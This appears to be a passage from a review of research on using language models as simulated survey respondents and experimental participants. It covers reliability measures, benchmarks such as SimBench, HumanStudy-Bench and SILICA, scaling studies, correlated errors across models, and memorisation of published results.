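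*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compares simulated respondents with people who answered the same political questions twice, ten days apart. The people moved to the opposite side of the scale 8.1% of the time. Simulated respondents built by existing methods did so 14.9–18.1% of the time with the model Qwen3.8-27B, but with Gemma 4, nearly every kind of simulated respondent switched sides less often than people. A researcher who used the Qwen respondents to track opinion over time would report changes that never happened.

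Much of the excess switching comes from attempts to make simulated groups more varied. Researchers raise the temperature, add backstories or tell the model to avoid stereotypes, and on Qwen this often just makes each agent's answers more random. Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona lasting quirks, such as a strong Democrat who is somewhat more conservative than other Democrats on climate. They also adjusted the model's probabilities to favour its most likely answers. On Qwen, these agents switched sides 7.4% of the time. The relationships between their answers to different questions were also closer to the human pattern than those of other agents with similar retest consistency, though a second human sample would be closer still.

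The right human consistency figure to compare an agent with depends on the time between the two surveys. Some people's opinions change within ten days, so Bang and colleagues treat the human retest as a lower bound on how reliably people report their opinions. Park and colleagues found that, on 108 of 131 shared questions, their participants answered more consistently over two weeks than members of a panel did over two years. Nothing happens to an agent between two runs, so the fairest comparison would be with people asked again immediately, but they would remember their first answers.

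### Cheap checks before a human survey

Retesting people costs money, so a researcher may first want to know whether a simulation is worth validating. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) propose two checks that need little or no human data. They asked models to rate, from 1 to 6, how much various claims could harm particular groups. The models answered as a man, as a woman and as an average person.

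The first check is arithmetical. The average opinion should be a mixture of men's and women's opinions:

average = q × men + (1 − q) × women, with q between 0 and 1.

If simulated men rate a claim 2 and simulated women rate it 4, an average of 5 is impossible. An average of 3.5 passes this weak test and implies a population that is 25% male. A strong test requires the same mix of men and women for every claim on a topic. If men rate the next claim 3, women rate it 5 and the average is again 3.5, the implied population is 75% male. The two results together fail the strong test, although each passes the weak one.

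Neumann and colleagues ran these tests on 96 combinations of model, divisive topic and prompt wording. Only 12 combinations passed the weak test on at least 80% of claims, and 2 on at least 90%. Nineteen passed the strong test.

Some of these failures may not be errors of logic. If a model gave all three personas the same underlying opinion, random variation would put the average between the other two only about a third of the time. The model would fail the weak test because it had erased the difference between men and women. A pass can be equally uninformative, as when Amazon's Titan model passed the strong test on one topic with every possible value of q, from an all-female population to an all-male one.

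The second check compares the gap between men and women with common knowledge. There should be no gap on claims such as "A circle is round" and a clear one on claims about abortion. None of the nine models passed both parts. The first part is strict, and GPT-4.1 failed it with a gap of only 0.12 points. The abortion part is lenient because any significant gap counts as a pass. A small human survey implied a true gap of about 1.8 points on abortion, but the oldest version of GPT-3.5 passed with a gap of 3.4 and GPT-4.1 passed with only 0.4.

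Fine-tuning one version of GPT-3.5 on average human ratings of 40 claims brought its gaps into line with expectations and the survey on every topic tested. But its score on the weak test fell from 44% to 19%, even though the training examples included ratings for men, women and everyone together.

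## Comparison with human survey answers

Most of the tests so far compare an agent's answers with what a writer expected or with the agent's other answers. Neither comparison can show that real people would answer the same way. A comparison with survey data can, because a survey records what share of a group chose each option, so nobody has to decide what a given persona should think.

These tests can only use questions that people have already answered. Nearly all of the tests also use multiple-choice questions, because distributions of free-text answers are hard to compare.

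### Total variation distance and the SimBench score

The usual measure of the gap between two response distributions is the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TVD = ½ × Σ |human share − predicted share|, summed over the options.

Suppose people split 70/20/10 over three options and a model predicts 50/30/20. The differences are 20, 10 and 10 points, and half their sum is 20 points, so the total variation distance (TVD) is 0.20. This means a fifth of the simulated group would have to change their answers to match the human split.

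An error of 0.20 is small on some questions and large on others. *SimBench*, a benchmark built from human data, therefore compares the model with a guesser who gives every option an equal share:

score = 100 × (1 − TVD of the model / TVD of the equal guess).

The equal guess is 0.367 from the human answers in this example, so the model scores 100 × (1 − 0.20/0.367), or about 45. Other predictions for the same question would score as follows:

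| Prediction | TVD | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 70/20/10 | 0 | 100 |
| 50/30/20 | 0.20 | 45 |
| 100/0/0 | 0.30 | 18 |
| Equal shares | 0.37 | 0 |
| 10/80/10 | 0.60 | −64 |

This formula is undefined when people split evenly, because the equal guess is then perfect and the denominator is zero. The benchmark avoids this by dividing by the equal guess's average distance over the whole dataset, so the same error gets different scores in different datasets. A TVD of 0.20 scores 50 where the average distance is 0.40, and −33 where people are more evenly divided and the average is 0.15.

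### How well 45 models predicted human answers

The benchmark combines 20 datasets of attitude surveys, personality tests, gambles, moral dilemmas, quizzes and joke ratings, with participants from more than 130 countries. One test set has 7,167 cases, each about all the participants in a dataset. The other has 6,343 cases from five large surveys, each about a group that shares one attribute, such as an age bracket.

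The researchers prompt the model to act as a group of people with certain characteristics and give the percentage that would choose each option. This tests how well a model can estimate people's answers, which is not quite the same as running many agents and counting their replies. The researchers also tried calculating the percentages from chat models' next-word probabilities, which is closer to counting replies. Every chat model they tested did much worse this way, and many scored far below zero.

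Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.80 out of 100. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 34.5, and 34 of the 45 models scored below 20. Ten models, all with 13 billion parameters or fewer, did worse than the equal guess. Claude's average TVD was 0.19, compared with 0.35 for the equal guess. A score of 40.80 doesn't show whether the predictions are closer to equal shares or to the human answers, because a model can also err by being too extreme. For example, the 100/0/0 prediction in the table is 0.30 from the human answers and 0.67 from equal shares. The paper's interpretation of the score, that the predictions are closer to equal shares, therefore doesn't follow.

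Each tenfold increase in model size raised scores by roughly the same number of points. Llama-3.1's chat versions scored −0.2 with 8 billion parameters, 16.6 with 70 billion and 28.4 with 405 billion, a gain of about 17 points per tenfold increase. The pattern is less regular in other model families. Gemma-3, for example, did no better with 27 billion parameters than with 12 billion.

Longer reasoning did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason before answering, and o4-mini's rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning effort. The researchers hypothesize that step-by-step reasoning makes the models' predictions too rational, whereas people often answer by rules of thumb.

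Models' scores on *SimBench* correlated at 0.94 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many academic subjects, at 0.71 with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and at 0.48 with a mathematics competition. These figures come from only eight models, three of them Llama models of different sizes. The 95% intervals are about 0.69 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro and 0.01 to 0.94 for Arena, so MMLU-Pro may not predict *SimBench* scores better than Arena does. *SimBench* first appeared in October 2025, and none of the 45 models it tested is current.

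### Instruction tuning and divided opinions

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a helpful assistant. *SimBench* compares 13 base models with their tuned versions. Tuning added up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The gain shrank steadily as human answers became more divided, and on the most divided questions the tuned models did worse than the base models.

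The researchers used normalised entropy to measure how divided the answers were. It is 0 when everyone chooses the same option and 1 when the options are equally popular. Tuning stopped helping at about 0.8, which on a yes-or-no question is a split of roughly 76 to 24. The invented nurses' 62 to 38 split over the petrol tax is more even, so it falls in the range where tuning does harm.

The proposed explanation is that the two kinds of training reward different behaviour. If 70% of writers finish a sentence one way and 30% another, a base model minimises its error by giving the two endings probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Later training rewards whole answers, so if the first ending receives slightly more reward, the model gets the most reward by producing it every time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the base model, which reduces this tendency but does not eliminate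 it.

On average, tuning still raised scores by 4.7 points. The researchers split this into a gain of 6.5 points, probably from following instructions better, and a loss of 1.7 points from less varied predictions.

The loss is hard to separate from the way it was measured. The base models' predictions came from next-word probabilities, but the tuned models were asked to state percentages, so the two groups differ in method as well as training. Many of the base models also scored close to zero overall. A model with no information about the population can still score well on divided questions by spreading its predictions evenly, because people's answers to those questions are split almost equally. Some of the base models' advantage may therefore come from uninformed, even predictions rather than a more accurate representation of human diversity.

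Newer models still produce too little variety in some cases and too much in others. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, gave three models six facts about each of 340 Americans and asked how each person had answered two questions about vaccines. On whether vaccines are safe, 26% of the real respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted this answer for none of them, Gemini 3 Flash for 1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 5%. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone agreed, while Claude predicted that 34% disagreed, compared with 4% of the real respondents.

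### Individual accuracy and group accuracy

A single score for a group cannot show where the error came from. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReliMap, a scheme that divides a simulation into three layers. The base distribution is how the model answers with no persona. Profile conditioning is how its answers change when it receives facts about a particular person. Population aggregation combines the answers for many people into a group result.

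The study ran eleven models on four questions. Three were survey questions about which party Germans feel closest to, how immigrants affect a country's development, and whether churches have too much power. The fourth was about the attitudes of 150 Chinese social media users to the collapse of Luckin Coffee's share price.

With no persona, total variation distance (TVD) ranged from 0.13 to 0.83, and larger models were not consistently better. These figures partly reflect Wang and colleagues' decision to have the models always choose the most likely next word, which pushes repeated prompts towards a single answer. On the Luckin Coffee question, GPT-4.1's TVD was 0.747, exactly the score it would get if it labelled every user an amused bystander, when 25.3% of users had that attitude.

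Adding facts about each person made the models better at predicting individual answers, with diminishing returns. Larger models gained more. On the German party question, Qwen3-235B was right 13% of the time with no facts, 31% with 20 facts and 41% with all 100. Qwen3-8B improved only from 27% to 29%.

The most informative fifth of the facts carried about half of the total information about people's answers, and the least informative half carried 15–22%. On parties and immigration, but not on religion, accuracy tracked the amount of information in the persona more closely than the number of facts. The totals are rough because Wang and colleagues scored each fact separately, so information shared by two facts is counted twice. Calculating the totals also requires the human answers, which a researcher planning a new survey won't have.

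Their most important finding is that better predictions of individuals do not always give a better picture of the group. Imagine 100 people, of whom 60 support a policy and 40 oppose it:

| Simulation | Supporters right (of 60) | Opponents right (of 40) | Individual accuracy | Predicted split | TVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone supports it | 60 | 0 | 60% | 100/0 | 0.40 |
| Random answers in the right proportions | 36 | 16 | 52% | 60/40 | 0 |
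| Mistakes mostly in one direction | 60 | 20 | 80% | 80/20 | 0.20 |
| Mistakes that cancel out | 50 | 30 | 80% | 60/40 | 0 |

If a simulation turns *a* supporters into opponents and *b* opponents into supporters, individual accuracy is 1 − (*a* + *b*)/100, while TVD is |*a* − *b*|/100. Mistakes in opposite directions therefore cancel out in TVD but not in accuracy. The third simulation predicts individuals far more accurately than the second, but its estimate of the group's overall support is off by 20 points.

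Wang and colleagues gave three of the models additional facts in steps to see whether accuracy and group fit would move in opposite directions. They did in 26% of the steps (18 of 69). For example, when Qwen3-235B received more facts about people's backgrounds before answering the immigration question, its accuracy rose by 9% in relative terms, but it overused the answer "quite good" even more and its group fit worsened (TVD rose from 0.197 to 0.218). Both measures changed by at least 5% in only five of the 18 steps, and smaller changes could be noise.

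Huang and Lee got similarly mixed results when they changed only the style of the prompt. Presenting each person as a formal survey record raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's weighted agreement with individuals' answers on one question by 0.046, on a scale where 1 is perfect. However, its predicted distribution of answers for the group became less accurate, and its average squared error rose. Weighted agreement can rise even when error does because it also depends on how widely the predictions are spread. An ordinary statistical model using the same six facts about each person agreed better with individuals' answers than the language models did in four of six comparisons, although it had the advantage of learning from other respondents' answers to the same question.

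ReliMap also found that TVD fell quickly as simulated people were added but levelled off at about 50–100, whereas the error of a sample of real respondents kept falling towards zero as the sample grew. Adding agents reduces variance, the random error from having few answers, but not bias, the error the agents share. If a model's agents support a policy 70% of the time and the true figure is 60%, then 100 agents give an estimate of 70% with a margin of about 9 points. Ten thousand agents still give 70%, with a margin of 0.9 points, which looks precise but excludes the true figure.

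### Whether larger models will close the gap

Better models might remove bias that adding agents cannot. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* with 85 small models of different sizes. The models had the same architecture and source of training text, but the amount of computation used to train them varied by a factor of 100. They predicted group answers to the World Values Survey, people's choices in psychology experiments, and how individual Americans answered a 2019 survey, given their answers in earlier years.

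Error fell smoothly as computation increased on all three tasks, and computation alone explained 85–97% of the variation in error. Ziems and colleagues then tested 35 larger base models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to link these errors to practical accuracy and general ability. General ability explained 60% of the variation in how well models simulated Canadians, but only 8% for people in Myanmar and 6% for Pakistanis. The link between general ability and simulation accuracy was stronger for places whose cities appear more often in the training text.

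Their forecasts vary widely by task. They estimate that accuracy on one learning experiment would rise from 72% to 90% with about 40 times more computation. For predicting Americans' later answers, they estimate that raising accuracy from the best model's 65% to 70% would require more than 1,000 times more computation, and that accuracy would never exceed 77%.

Ziems and colleagues' forecast for Myanmar looks too optimistic. They calculate that 83 times more computation could reduce the error from 0.48 (on a different measure from TVD) to nearly zero, which assumes that the error falls in a straight line. But they describe scaling as a power law, in which each increase in computation shrinks the error by a constant factor and never eliminates it. With the same slope of −0.25, that increase would reduce the error only to about 0.16.

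The researchers do not expect scale alone to help with about a third of the psychology experiments. Larger models were no better at matching people's aversion to risk, or at learning in tasks where the rewards of different options are related. Even after fine-tuning on the experiments, larger models had no clear advantage on four of the five hardest tasks. Some of this may be a limit on prediction rather than a fault in the models, since the same person's attitude to risk can change between sessions.

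All these models were base models, so the results do not carry over directly to the assistants that most researchers use. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested sixteen models, including some of the strongest available in December 2026. They express each model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be equally accurate on average. For a question with true shares θ, a sample of n people has an expected squared error of

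Σ θ(1 − θ) / n, summed over the options.

A model is worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a sample of size r.

On 961 questions from older surveys, the open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, estimated how people answered as accurately as a random sample of 6–8 respondents would. GPT-6 Astra was as accurate as a sample of 21, and Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a sample of 23. Giving every option an equal share was as accurate as a sample of 4, and using another population's real answers to the same question was as accurate as a sample of 10. On a question that splits people 60/40, a sample of 23 typically misses the true share by about 10 percentage points (√(0.6 × 0.4 / 23) ≈ 0.10).

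Better models are therefore better simulators, as Ziems and colleagues predicted, but progress is slow in absolute terms. They also expect that simulating people in well-represented places such as Canada will become more reliable than surveying them. The best current model is far from this. Even on 250 recent polls, mostly from the United States and Western Europe, its simulation was as informative as interviewing 49 people, while ordinary polls interview hundreds or thousands. Adding such a simulation to 1,000 interviews makes the result about as accurate as 1,049 interviews.

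The average also hides some very large errors. The best model was more accurate than 23 respondents on three-quarters of the older questions, but the tenth of questions on which it did worst accounted for half of its total squared error.

### Errors that models share

Trusting the answers on which several models agree works poorly because the models make the same mistakes. Combined in the best possible way, the sixteen models were as accurate as a sample of 25 respondents, whereas they would have matched a sample of 207 if their errors had been unrelated. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time.

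*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) found a similar pattern with six mostly older models on 60 questions in 12 countries. The models shared 58% of the variation in their errors, and about two-thirds of this shared error was the same in every country. These errors cancel when a researcher compares countries. If every model overstates support for a policy by 15 points in both France and Japan, the predicted difference is still right. But other errors varied by country, so the average error fell only from 20 points for a single country to 17 points for the difference between two countries.

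Real answers improve predictions much more than extra models do. Zerhoudi used data from seven countries to estimate the error on each question and subtracted it from the predictions for the other five, which reduced their average error from 19 points to 13. Bang and colleagues put real results from the same survey into the prompt. On 246 weekly American poll questions, Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a sample of 31 respondents by itself and 33 when combined with twelve other models. With the real results of three other questions in its prompt, it was as accurate as a sample of 38, and with half the survey, 50. For subgroups such as Republicans or young adults, it was as accurate as a sample of 27 group members by itself and 163 when it was given the whole population's answers. A model used this way needs real survey results, so it can extend a survey but not replace it.

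### Tasks, populations and disciplines

TrustSim's ten disciplines had such similar average scores that they could all be equally hard. Comparisons with human answers show much larger differences, but these don't follow the boundaries between disciplines, so knowing that a simulation belongs to political science or psychology does little to predict whether it will work. On *SimBench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 48 on a survey of African countries and 20 on a similar survey of Latin American ones. It scored 71 on one set of moral dilemmas and −38 on another, though the first set has only 15 cases. In the experiments that Ziems and colleagues studied, some tasks in which people repeatedly choose between options with unknown rewards were among the most improved by scale, and others were among the least.

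How well models simulate a group depends on the attribute that defines it. Asking models to simulate a specific group instead of the whole population lowered SimBench scores by 9.9 points when religious practice defined the group and by 5.0 points for political views, but by only 1.5 points for age and 1.2 for gender. The researchers chose these questions because groups answer them differently, so the loss on an ordinary questionnaire would probably be smaller.

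They also conclude that models predict stated opinions better than choices, because the top five models did poorly on gambles and on the larger set of moral dilemmas. The scoring may exaggerate this difference, since modest errors produce low scores on datasets where people split almost evenly. In a regression that adjusts for how divided people were, the average TVD over more than two dozen models was about 0.10 lower on the gambles than on the African survey. The paper also lists conspiracy beliefs among the subjects on which even the best models often do worse than equal guessing (a score below zero), but the top five models scored between 16 and 33 there. The same five models scored below zero on a test of manipulative attitudes and on the ratings of jokes.

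### Whether models have already seen the answers

Survey organisations publish their results, so a model may have read them during training. A high score would then reflect memory rather than an ability to predict people's answers. *SimBench* gives several reasons to think this matters little. Most of its data are in specialised files that web scrapers cannot easily read, and a model that had read individual responses would still have to add them up for each group. Scores on the well-known American surveys are also far from perfect.

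These arguments don't rule out partial memory. Pollsters' reports and press releases are ordinary web text and contain the percentages themselves. A model that roughly remembers a figure will score well but not perfectly. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) reports a direct test. Three models declined all 180 requests to recite the published figures for a named survey question. When asked instead which source an estimate rested on, they named the right organisation or survey in 30 of 90 replies. The models may therefore have had a rough memory of the results, even though they did not recite the figures.

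The evidence of memorisation is stronger for the well-known General Social Survey. In tests by Bang and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 was as informative as 345 respondents on 21 questions from that survey, compared with 13–79 respondents on the other six survey programmes. A researcher who validated a simulation on the General Social Survey alone would greatly overestimate its accuracy elsewhere.

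The models could not have memorised the answers to the 250 recent polls, because pollsters conducted them after all sixteen models had been trained. The models ranked in almost the same order as on the older questions, with a rank correlation of 0.98, so memorisation does not explain why some are better than others. It could still have inflated their scores on the older questions. Comparing those scores with scores on the recent polls would not measure the inflation, because the recent polls cover countries that models simulate better anyway.

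New polls also often repeat old questions. For 44 of the weekly American questions, the same pollster had already asked the question within the previous five weeks. The earlier result was as informative as 286 respondents, while the models alone were as informative as between 18 and 86.

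## Human experiments repeated with simulated participants

A survey measures what people answer, while an experiment measures what changes their answers. Researchers assign participants at random to different conditions, such as reading or not reading a leaflet, and compare the averages. The difference is the treatment effect. A simulation can match people's overall average and still miss the effect, as in this invented experiment on a leaflet about a new bus lane, with equal numbers in each condition:

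| | Support without leaflet | Support with leaflet | Overall average | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 60% | 50% | +20 points |
| Simulation A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Simulation B | 65% | 85% | 75% | +20 points |

Simulation A has the right average, but its agents ignored the leaflet. Simulation B overstates support by 25 points in both conditions, so the error cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. A campaign deciding whether to print the leaflet should prefer B. But errors cancel only if they are the same in both conditions. If an agent guesses what the leaflet is for and changes its mind to comply, it adds an error only to the condition with the leaflet.

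### 156 experiments in psychology and management

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) repeated 156 published experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. *Nature Computational Science* published the study in 2025 as *A Large-Scale Replication of Scenario-Based Experiments in Psychology and Management*. In a scenario-based experiment, participants read about an invented situation and say how they would respond, which suits a model that handles only text. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, the experiments appeared in five leading journals over a decade and involved nearly 700 tests of main effects and more than 160 of interactions. A main effect is the overall difference that one manipulation makes, and an interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another,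 as when a leaflet persuades cyclists but not drivers.

The models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects and 46–63% of the interactions. The simulated effects were two to three times as large as the human ones, measured by Fisher's z (a rescaled correlation). When the original study had found no significant effect, the models produced one 68–83% of the time.

The simulations therefore produce significant effects almost as often where people showed none as where people showed one, so a significant result in a simulation is weak evidence that an effect exists. The direction of the result is more informative. A simulation that produced significant results 80% of the time but in random directions would reproduce only about 40% of the real effects.

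Li Ning, who led the team, suggests that the inflation arises because people get distracted and differ from one another, while repeated calls to one model do not. Suppose a message raises people's average rating by 0.1 points, ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, and each condition has 100 participants. The difference is 0.6 times its standard error, below the threshold of about 2 for significance. If agents shift by the same 0.1 points but their ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference is 2.4 standard errors, which is significant. Comparing effects in the original units would remove this part of the inflation, because the simulation gets the shift right and only the spread wrong. Some of the human null results may also reflect real effects that the original samples were too small to detect.

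Hullman and colleagues report that the share of main effects the models reproduced fell from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. Li says the models tended to choose ethically safe answers even when the researchers told them to ignore social norms.

Simulated participants reproduce interactions poorly in other fields too. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) tested 133 published findings about media effects and reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) but only 6 of 22 interactions (27%). Human replications show a similar gap, because interactions need larger samples. Larger models seem to do better, at least within one family. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated nine laboratory experiments in operations management. The smallest Qwen model failed on six of them, and the largest succeeded on seven.

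These studies count successes and failures. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the sizes of predicted and actual effects in 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the results and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. In a second archive of 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

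GPT-4 nevertheless overestimated the effects, which a correlation does not measure. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reanalysed 156 comparisons from the 70 experiments, all of which the original researchers had made hypotheses about (these are unrelated to the 156 experiments in Cui and colleagues' study). The correlation was 0.81, but GPT-4's average squared error was only 10% lower than that of predicting no effect every time. Shrinking each prediction by a factor estimated from the other experiments increased this reduction to 66%. GPT-4 was therefore much better at ranking the interventions than at estimating how well they would work.

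### HumanStudy-Bench

A replication can fail because the model is a poor stand-in for people or because the researcher rebuilt the experiment badly. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tries to standardise the rebuilding. A language model reads a published paper and fills in a checklist, and human reviewers decide whether the paper documents its materials and statistics well enough. The model then extracts the instructions, conditions, tests and human results, and the reviewers correct any extraction errors. The platform runs agents, as many as the study had participants, through the original sequence of trials. Ordinary statistical software then repeats the original analysis on the agents' answers.

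The first set contains 12 classic studies, chosen from about 100, on biases in judgment, games played for money, and social psychology. Liu and colleagues ran ten models in four designs: no persona, an instruction to act as a human participant, that instruction plus demographic facts, and both of these plus a life story.

They score two things. The Probability Alignment Score (PAS) measures whether people and agents support the same conclusion. It converts each test result into a probability that the effect exists, π, and calculates

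PAS = π(people) × π(agents) + [1 − π(people)] × [1 − π(agents)].

In a study of false consensus, the tendency to think that others share one's choices, the human evidence gives a π of almost exactly 1. If the agents' weak result gives a π of 0.13, the score is 1 × 0.13 + 0 × 0.87 = 0.13. The paper's worked example gives 0.20, which does not follow from this formula. If the human evidence is evenly balanced (π = 0.5), the score is 0.5 whatever the agents do. The version used for the results also separates positive from negative effects, so a strong effect in the wrong direction scores close to zero.

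The Effect Consistency Score (ECS) measures how closely simulated effect sizes match human ones, using the same concordance coefficient that Zhang and colleagues used for self-descriptions.

The best PAS was 0.53 and the best ECS was 0.27, both out of 1. Liu and colleagues estimate that a perfect human replication would score only 0.93 on the ECS because the original results contain some noise. The agents' main weakness was in reproducing the pattern of effects. No agent's effect sizes had a correlation above 0.31 with the human ones, so a researcher could not rely on these agents to predict which of several manipulations would work best.

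A companion paper from May 2026, *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues), describes the failures in more detail. It scores only the 45 hypotheses that later human studies support. When people showed an effect in one direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite effect. Of the simulated effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. In a famous framing experiment, people prefer a sure outcome when the options are described as gains and a gamble when they are described as losses, but agents often chose the sure outcome under both descriptions. In another study, students rated their peers as 1.71 points more comfortable with campus drinking than themselves, while the median gap among agents was 0.63 points.

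These failures partly reflect the choice of benchmark. The ECS compares agents with the original published effect, and later human studies often found smaller effects. The framing effect was 1.05 in the original study, but the companion paper lists later estimates of 0.31, 0.52 and 0.97, though the measures differ slightly. An agent effect of 0.4 would fall within the range of these later estimates but still count as less than half the human effect. The ceiling of 0.93 has the same problem, because it was calculated as if the original figures were correct. The models were also mostly small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano.

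In both papers, adding demographic facts helped a little, and life stories helped with some effects and hurt with others. The results differ for mixing the answers of all ten models. The mixture did worse than a typical single model in the original paper, but at least as well as most in the companion paper. A change in scoring may explain this difference. The original paper averaged scores on a scale that gives great weight to extreme values, so three tests scoring 0.5, 0.5 and 0.0001 averaged 0.04. The companion paper uses the ordinary average, which is 0.33 for the same scores.

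### Groups of agents in SILICA

In most of these experiments, each participant answers alone. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) introduced SILICA, which has agents play games with one another and compares the outcomes with published human results. The paper tested twelve open-weight models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

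In one of the games, a public goods game, four players receive 20 points in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool gives every player 0.4 points, so contributing a point gives the group 1.6 points but leaves the contributor 0.6 points worse off. People typically start by contributing about half their points and gradually contribute less as the game goes on. A simulation passes if the 90% interval for its difference from the human figure lies within a margin that Bin Tareaf fixed in advance.

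| Measure | Human result | Models that match |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods, first round | about 50% contributed | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods, last round | about 15% contributed | 0 of 11 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | cooperation in 20–50% of choices | 0 of 12 |
| Ultimatum game | average offer of 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Agreeing on a name for something | groups always agree | 10 of 12 |
| Minority needed to overturn that name | 21–25% of the group | 0 of 7 |

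Agents therefore begin roughly as people do and then diverge. Contributions fell over the ten rounds for only one model and rose for seven. Even the agreement in the first round may mean little, because half is an obvious default. Two of the eight models that matched people in that round gave exactly half in every run, whereas people's contributions varied.

Letting players pay to punish one another raises contributions in human groups. Among agents, it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare, and contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. A researcher using these agents to test a system of fines could wrongly conclude that fines reduce cooperation.

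Bin Tareaf also varied details of the set-up. Changing what agents were told, such as giving them a selfish persona, significantly altered behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons, which is reasonable because people might react too. Changing only the presentation significantly altered behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, but some of these shifts were very large. For example, reversing the order in which two actions were listed cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

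He grades each finding by how much evidence supports it. An exploratory finding holds in at least one model. A robust finding also survives most of the changes to the set-up in three model families and does not reverse when the payoffs change. A transferable finding must also match the figure measured in people and arise the same way as it does among them. Only the formation of conventions was robust, and no finding was transferable. The models were small, so the grades may not apply to the leading ones.

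### Behaviour or memorised studies

Famous experiments, like published survey results, may be in a model's training text. The sharpest dispute about this concerns the naming game, in which pairs of players choose names for something until the whole group gradually settles on one. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported in 2025 that groups of agents develop such conventions by themselves. Barrie and Törnberg objected that models would produce the same results if they were reproducing experiments from their training text, and Ashery and colleagues published a reply.

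Bin Tareaf tested models with altered payoffs, under which the textbook behaviour is no longer the best choice. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or gets nothing. People often reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, the second player receives 40 points for rejecting, so the sensible rule is to reject anything lower. The only model that followed this rule was also the only one trained for step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which fits the human threshold but not the new payoffs. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even one of 10 points, which fits neither the new payoffs nor the human pattern.

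Another result looks even more like memorization. People often stop cooperating in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, when nobody can retaliate. In a version where cooperating always gave a higher payoff than defecting, Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds.

In the naming game, every agent saw the same ten names in the same order, and several models agreed from the first interaction, always on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf initially took this as a sign that the models were retrieving a known result. When he shuffled the list separately for each agent, five of the fast models still settled on a single name, but they needed 75–129 interactions instead of 50 or fewer. A standard mathematical model of the game takes about 2,000. The agents had a head start because they were copies of one model and preferred the same labels, unlike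 strangers in a laboratory. They reached the human outcome largely because of this shared preference, and they need not have remembered the experiment.

Liu and colleagues argue that memorisation does not explain the results of *HumanStudy-Bench*. The models recognised most of the studies but still failed to reproduce them, and they did worst on the well-known economic games. Rewording the tasks and removing identifying details changed the PAS by at most 5.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that knowing a result is not enough to reproduce it. The evidence is weaker for the effects that agents did reproduce, since memory may explain some of them.

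Testing models on unpublished results avoids this problem. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions still correlated highly with the results of experiments that had not been published or posted when its training data ended. Such tests are rare. Anthis and colleagues reviewed 53 simulation studies and found only one that had compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with people's predictions. It was an earlier version of the Ashokkumar study, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*.

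### What a matched effect proves

Even a match on an unpublished experiment can be uninformative. Many interventions have little effect, and in those cases a simulation whose agents do not respond to the intervention will match the human result. Shao and colleagues propose comparing every simulation with a "zero reference" that always predicts no effect.

The usual test of a match is the one that SILICA uses, with a 90% interval and a chosen margin. With a human effect b and a standard error SE, the zero reference passes whenever

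|b| + 1.645 × SE < margin.

Anyone can calculate the zero reference from the published human study before running any agents. If the zero reference passes, a simulation's pass cannot show that the agents responded to the intervention. If the zero reference fails and the simulation passes, Shao and colleagues say this can be evidence that the agents responded.

On GPT-4's predictions for the 70 survey experiments, with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, the results were:

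| | Number of the 156 comparisons |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 matches the human effect | 58 |
| Expected matches from equally noisy predictions that ignore the intervention | 61.4 |
| GPT-4 matches and so does the zero reference | 42 |
| GPT-4 matches and the zero reference does not | 16 |
| Expected in the row above from predictions that ignore the intervention | 1.6 |

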